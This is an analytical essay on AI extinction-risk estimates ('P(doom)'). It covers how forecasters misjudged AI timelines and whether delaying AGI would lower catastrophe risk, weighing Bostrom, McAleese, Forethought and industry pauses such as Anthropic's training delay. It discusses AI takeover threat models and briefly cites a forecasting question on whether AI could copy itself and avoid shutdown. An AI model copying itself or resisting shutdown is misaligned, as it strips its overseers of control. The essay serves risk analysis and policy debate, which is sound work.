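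Such surprises have been common. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and Todd notes that their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. AI did so in 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of the expert panel, a quarter gave this only a 30% chance by 2040. Todd had expected faster progress than most people and still gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate the speed of progress, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

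How much this should change a risk estimate depends on its deadline. The expert panel's forecasts implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the risk given AGI is 20% and any catastrophe follows quickly, that means a 4% risk by 2039. Someone who replaced the panel's timeline with Legg's 65% by 2028 would have to raise the risk by 2039 to at least 13%. (Legg's AGI may be easier to build than the panel's, and less dangerous, so the true correction could be smaller.)

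With a deadline of 2100, the correction is much smaller. The panel gave an 80% chance of AGI by then, so even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2100 would raise the risk by only a quarter. The skeptics in the 2023 project gave powerful AI a 90% chance, and certainty would raise their risk estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%. A mistake about timelines therefore can't explain why their estimates for 2100 were so low, unless early AGI is also much more dangerous than late AGI.

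Robins suggests that if superforecasters were so wrong about what AI could do, they may be just as wrong about the danger. This is reasonable, but Todd's results also partly support the skeptics. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would gain abilities, but they correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. A skeptic's low P(doom) depends more on expecting AI to change the world slowly than on expecting it to gain abilities slowly.

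### Whether the numbers are just guesses

Some people on these lists don't put much faith in the estimates. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", but he still gave 10–20%. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, but he considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Both men apparently think a guess can at least indicate whether a risk is large or small. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His point would be the same if the true number were 5% or 20%.

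If Hinton is right, that would help explain why many estimates have barely moved. A gut feeling isn't calculated by multiplying a timeline by a risk given AGI, so it won't change automatically when the timeline does. The history of these numbers would then mostly reflect how people's feelings responded to the news, which would make it a poor guide to whether early AGI is more dangerous.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) raises a more practical objection, that predictions of human extinction are hard to test. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, made forecasting more rigorous by having people predict something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right. This doesn't work well for a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Harford also doubts that an accurate number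 would be much use. He tells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a P(doom) of 10% whether to prepare for a misaligned AI or a terrorist with an obedient one.

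Harford sees some value in forecasts of smaller disasters. The AI forecasts in AIRO cover losses as small as a thousand lives, and people will be able to check those. Suppose one group gives a 30% chance that AI causes a disaster of that size by 2030, and another gives 3%. If the disaster happens, an observer should multiply by ten the odds that the first group understands the danger better. If it doesn't, the odds should shift towards the second group by a factor of only about 1.4, because both groups thought the disaster was unlikely. It would take many such forecasts to show that the more worried group was wrong.

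Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored predictions about the speed of AI in this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared their scenario's measurable predictions with what happened and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. Such scoring is a good way to check a timeline, and therefore the P(AGI) part of a risk estimate. It can't test the risk given AGI, because a scenario that predicted every 2025 benchmark correctly could still be wrong about whether AI kills anyone in 2030.

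Even forecasts of actual harm may do little to settle the disagreement. In the 2023 project, one of the best questions participants could find was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A thousand deaths would be stronger evidence than a test result, but the two sides could still interpret it differently. Some optimists on the expert panel expect smaller disasters to lead to protective laws, so they might reasonably lower their estimate of extinction risk after one.

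## Whether delaying AGI would lower the risk

Lifland, Wijk and apparently the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think AGI would be more dangerous if it came early. That doesn't mean delaying AGI would make it safer, because an early date and a high risk may have the same cause. A delay that leaves that cause in place won't reduce the risk.

### Two kinds of world

Suppose AGI will eventually arrive, and the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In a racing world, where developers compete fiercely, AGI has an 80% chance of coming early and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. In a calm world, those figures are 20% and 10%. Within each world, the risk doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The table sorts 100 equally likely futures.

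| | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Racing world | 40 futures, 16 catastrophes | 10 futures, 4 catastrophes |
| Calm world | 10 futures, 1 catastrophe | 40 futures, 4 catastrophes |
| Both | 50 futures, 17 catastrophes | 50 futures, 8 catastrophes |
| Risk | 34% | 16% |

Someone with these beliefs should put the risk at 34% if AGI comes early and 16% if it comes late, even though the date has no effect on the risk. If an earthquake destroyed enough chip factories to make AGI late in all 100 futures, 25 would end in catastrophe, as many as before. Those 25 would include 16 of the 40 racing futures that would otherwise have had AGI early.

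By contrast, a treaty that ended the race, turning every racing world into a calm one, would cut the risk from 25% to 10%. AGI would usually come later too, but the delay wouldn't cause the drop in risk.

The date might also affect the risk directly. If a late arrival lowered the risk by five percentage points in both kinds of world, the forecasts would be 34% for early AGI and 11% for late AGI. Waiting would account for only 5 of the 23 points between them.

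A shared cause of early AGI and lower risk can also hide a benefit of waiting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that present methods may be unusually safe. Like Leike, it points out that language models start out with a lot of information about human values, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come from present methods, so an early date would be some evidence that alignment will go well. Forethought still expects the overall risk to be lower on longer timelines.

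Wijk's risk estimate was 63 percentage points lower for AGI after 2060 than for AGI in 2025–2030, and Lifland's was 15 points lower. Neither difference is an estimate of how much a thirty-year delay would reduce the risk. Lifland attributed his mostly to what researchers and governments could do with more time, so much of it may be a real effect of the date. The fivefold increase in the expert panel's estimates is harder to interpret, because rapid progress might be a sign of a race or of AGI being easy to build.

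### Conditional and causal forecasts

Alexander illustrates the same problem with an election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues into 2027. This is a conditional forecast, in which the victory is evidence about the economy. A voter would rather have a causal forecast, which predicts what a Democratic victory would do to the economy.

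Prediction markets can't show whether delaying AGI would lower the risk, because they pay out only on events that people can observe. For example, nobody can observe how the economy would have done if the other party had won an election.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. A forecaster can add other facts to the question, such as the state of the economy before the election, and check whether the winner still makes a difference when those facts are the same. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI model. At least one company is already trying something like this, although there are no studies of how well it works.

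In the two-worlds example, the apparent effect of the date disappears once a forecaster knows one more fact, whether the world is racing or calm. The forecaster then gives a 40% risk in the racing world and 10% in the calm one, whether AGI comes early or late. With real forecasts, nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter. A forecaster can also hold too much fixed. Assuming the same amount of alignment research for early and late AGI, for example, would leave out one of the main benefits of waiting.

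The Institute is using Freeciv to study this skill. The Freeciv tests described earlier covered conditional forecasting. To test causal forecasting, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times. For example, they could delay one civilization's discovery of gunpowder by 20 turns, measure how much more often it loses a war, and compare the result with an AI model's prediction. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander thinks the gap between conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both.

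Surveys could ask how much the risk would change if an earthquake at chip factories delayed AGI by five years. This would be more useful than asking for the risk if AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040, because an earthquake would not be evidence of how hard AGI is to build or how careful its developers are. Any change in risk that respondents reported would therefore be their estimate of the delay's effect.

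### Other risks that build up during a delay

P(doom) counts only catastrophes caused by AI. A delay could therefore lower P(doom) but raise humanity's total existential risk by leaving more time for other catastrophes to occur.

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese expects that event either to cause a catastrophe or to produce an aligned system that can prevent all other catastrophes. If an aligned superintelligence could not prevent some of them, delaying it would add less risk than he assumes.

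Under his break-even test, a delay helps as long as each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds from other sources. He uses Toby Ord's estimates of those other risks from the 2020 book *The Precipice*. The last column spreads each risk evenly over a century.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Risk per century | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
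| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.09 |

The first four rows add up to only about 0.003 points a year, so if they were the only other dangers, McAleese thought humanity could wait a thousand years without adding much risk. New technologies raise the total to about 0.09 points a year, still only an eleventh of the one point a year by which he expected alignment research to lower the risk from AGI. If his estimate for alignment research is ten times too high, waiting would remove only slightly more risk than it adds.

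Dangerous technologies are also likely to bring their risk at particular times, so the order of inventions matters. Suppose a technology that makes engineered pandemics possible arrives in 2045 with a one-in-30 chance of catastrophe, and that aligned superintelligence would prevent it. On McAleese's line, superintelligence in 2040 carries a 32% risk. Waiting until 2050 lowers that to 22%, but adding the pandemic risk brings the total to about 25%, which is still well below 32%. If alignment research lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year, the same delay raises the total slightly, from 48% to 49%.

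McAleese would prefer to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a strategy Bostrom calls differential technological development. This could delay superintelligence without increasing the risk from engineered pandemics in the meantime.

More recent estimates of the harm from waiting are somewhat higher. Two Forethought authors each estimated the damage from catastrophes other than AI takeover, mainly wars and engineered pandemics. One put it at 3% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 and 5% if that happens by the end of 2045. The other gave 1.5% and 4.5%. The increases average 0.11 and 0.17 percentage points per year of waiting. They call these numbers guesses, and warn that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because early AI might make pandemics easier to engineer and great powers might fight over who gets superintelligence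 first. A long pause at that stage could therefore do more harm per year than one now.

McAleese's test also understates the case for waiting when the risk from AI is high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to build superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk, meaning the chance of some other catastrophe. Suppose the chance of building superintelligence safely is 50% now and 51% next year. That is a proportional improvement of 2%, so waiting is worthwhile if the background risk for the year is below about 2%. McAleese's test would put the limit at 1%. Binder's limit is higher because half of the futures lost to another catastrophe would have been lost to AI anyway.

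### A world without AGI

In *P(doom | no AGI) > 0* (2026), the LessWrong user hadad argues that people who want to stop AGI neglect other ways humanity could die out. If all AI development stopped, researchers might still learn to make mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) in 10 to 20 years. Perhaps five years later, a terrorist group or rogue state could release it and kill everyone. A nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction by itself, but it could leave the survivors more vulnerable to the next danger.

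hadad argues that humanity has to get AGI right only once, whereas without AGI it has to survive every other danger, unaided, forever. Stopping AGI may still be the better bargain for someone who puts P(doom | AGI) above 95%. For people with estimates between 5% and 95%, hadad sees the other dangers as a reason to lean towards making AGI safer, as in AI 2040's "Plan A", and away from preventing it.

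The argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. If other risks stayed at 0.09 percentage points a year, the cumulative risk from them would be about 0.9% over ten years but 59% over a thousand. hadad replies that political decisions are hard to reverse, so a ban meant to last ten years might last much longer. But getting AGI right once is enough only if the first aligned system can stop anyone from building a misaligned one later.

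### Costs to people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most detailed recent case against a long delay, but he considers what would be best for people who already exist, not what would minimize existential risk. According to a note at the start of an online copy, he planned to study existential risk as well but set it aside to keep the paper from growing longer.

Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it is built and goes well. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If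 success gave people 60 years instead, the risk would have to be below 33%.

Someone who wants to minimize existential risk could reach the opposite answer from the same facts. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. At Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 a year, about 22% of people alive today would die during the delay. The chance that each person alive today lives to see a successful superintelligence would fall from 80% to 66% (78% × 85%), even though humanity would be more likely to survive.

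When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate.

He also expects researchers to make moderate progress before AGI exists, very fast progress for a few weeks or months once they can study the real system, and fairly fast progress for about another year. He sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years after developers can build AGI but before they deploy it widely. In some, it is worth hurrying to reach the point where they can build it.

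The preference for hurrying comes largely from counting the people who would die while waiting, so it doesn't apply when comparing existential risks. The preference for a late pause does apply, because it depends on when safety research is most productive. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now, although the two men disagree about whether current systems are close enough to AGI to teach researchers most of what they need to know.

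A pause at the end means stopping when AGI is within reach and the pressure to continue is greatest. Bostrom thinks developers or governments may at least have a real choice then, whereas technical difficulty and investment largely determine how soon AGI becomes possible. When he models safety tests during the pause, the best plan is to proceed sooner if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't, which works only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

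### Who slows down, and for what purpose

A delay's effect on risk depends on who slows down and how they use the time. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay wasn't a response to an incident and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

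Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. The group's estimates implied that a year's pause at the start of takeoff would cut the risk by 35 percentage points. Even at that rate, a three-day delay would cut it by only about 0.3 points.

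Any benefit would have to come mostly from how Anthropic uses the six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. That could make the next model safer even if the delay didn't change when dangerous capabilities arrived. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

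Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much such waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's, but the two aren't independent because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling.

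| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects accumulate, but they remain modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that neither version would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

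Delaying AGI by limiting computing power might lower the risk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an auditor check this, and move most of the chips from research on new capabilities to serving customers and studying safety. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on longer-lasting controls. The delay would therefore lower the risk mainly if governments reached such an agreement.

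A company that slows down alone may also let a less careful rival take the lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which the chance of success is 80% if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if someone else does. Suppose Anthropic is sure to reach AGI first if it doesn't slow down, and that a delay would lower its own risk from 20% to 18%. The delay would then raise the overall risk if it gave the rival more than about a 9% chance of reaching AGI first.

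Slowing every American company removes that problem within the United States, but not with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. But Chinese companies also do their own research and could still catch up during a long slowdown.

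That is why many people want an international slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that lists 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of occasional decisions to slow down. He added that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls and should use the extra time to build them.

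The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, the project would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make things worse. If it came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Governments might exempt military projects, which would then do more of the work in secret. A pause might also create a compute overhang, or lead to a powerful enforcement system that outlasts its purpose. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, so the list supports designing a pause carefully but doesn't show that every pause would fail.

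### Where effort does the most good

Forethought argues that even if AGI is more dangerous when it comes early, it doesn't follow that people trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on futures with short timelines. Their work may remove more risk on a longer timeline, even if the risk there is lower. For example, a project does less good if it lowers a 90% risk by 0.1 percentage points on a short timeline than if it lowers a 20% risk by 0.5 points on a longer one.

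This kind of work has some advantages if AGI arrives early. Fewer people will have time to help, so each person's contribution matters more, and people who care about safety now have close ties to the leading companies. But a longer timeline gives them time to learn and gather resources. Forethought says the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. From 2027 to 2035, its resources would double at the lower rate and grow sixfold at the higher one.

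Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. A Forethought analysis compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming no takeover. Its two authors both rated the 2035 future highest. A sudden takeoff in the 2027 case would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while in the 2045 case China would be more likely to lead, which they think would give authoritarian governments more control over the future. They valued the 2035 future 29% and 54% more than the 2027 one. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

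Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve that. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. For work that aims to improve the future after AI rather than prevent a takeover, a high takeover risk on short timelines is a reason to focus on longer ones. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on a short timeline and 80% on a long one, the same improvement is worth a third more on the long timeline, because humanity is more likely to be around to benefit.

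These comparisons deliberately leave out how likely each timeline is. Someone who thinks the 2027 future is twice as likely as the 2035 one should favor the 2027 future even if their work would remove only about three quarters as much risk in it. So Jurkovic, whose timeline is very short, can reasonably urge people to press AI companies or California's government for a drastic slowdown within a year. Forethought published its note in January 2026, before timelines shortened further. It also warned that the same exercise on a different day could have led it to rate the short-timeline future highest.
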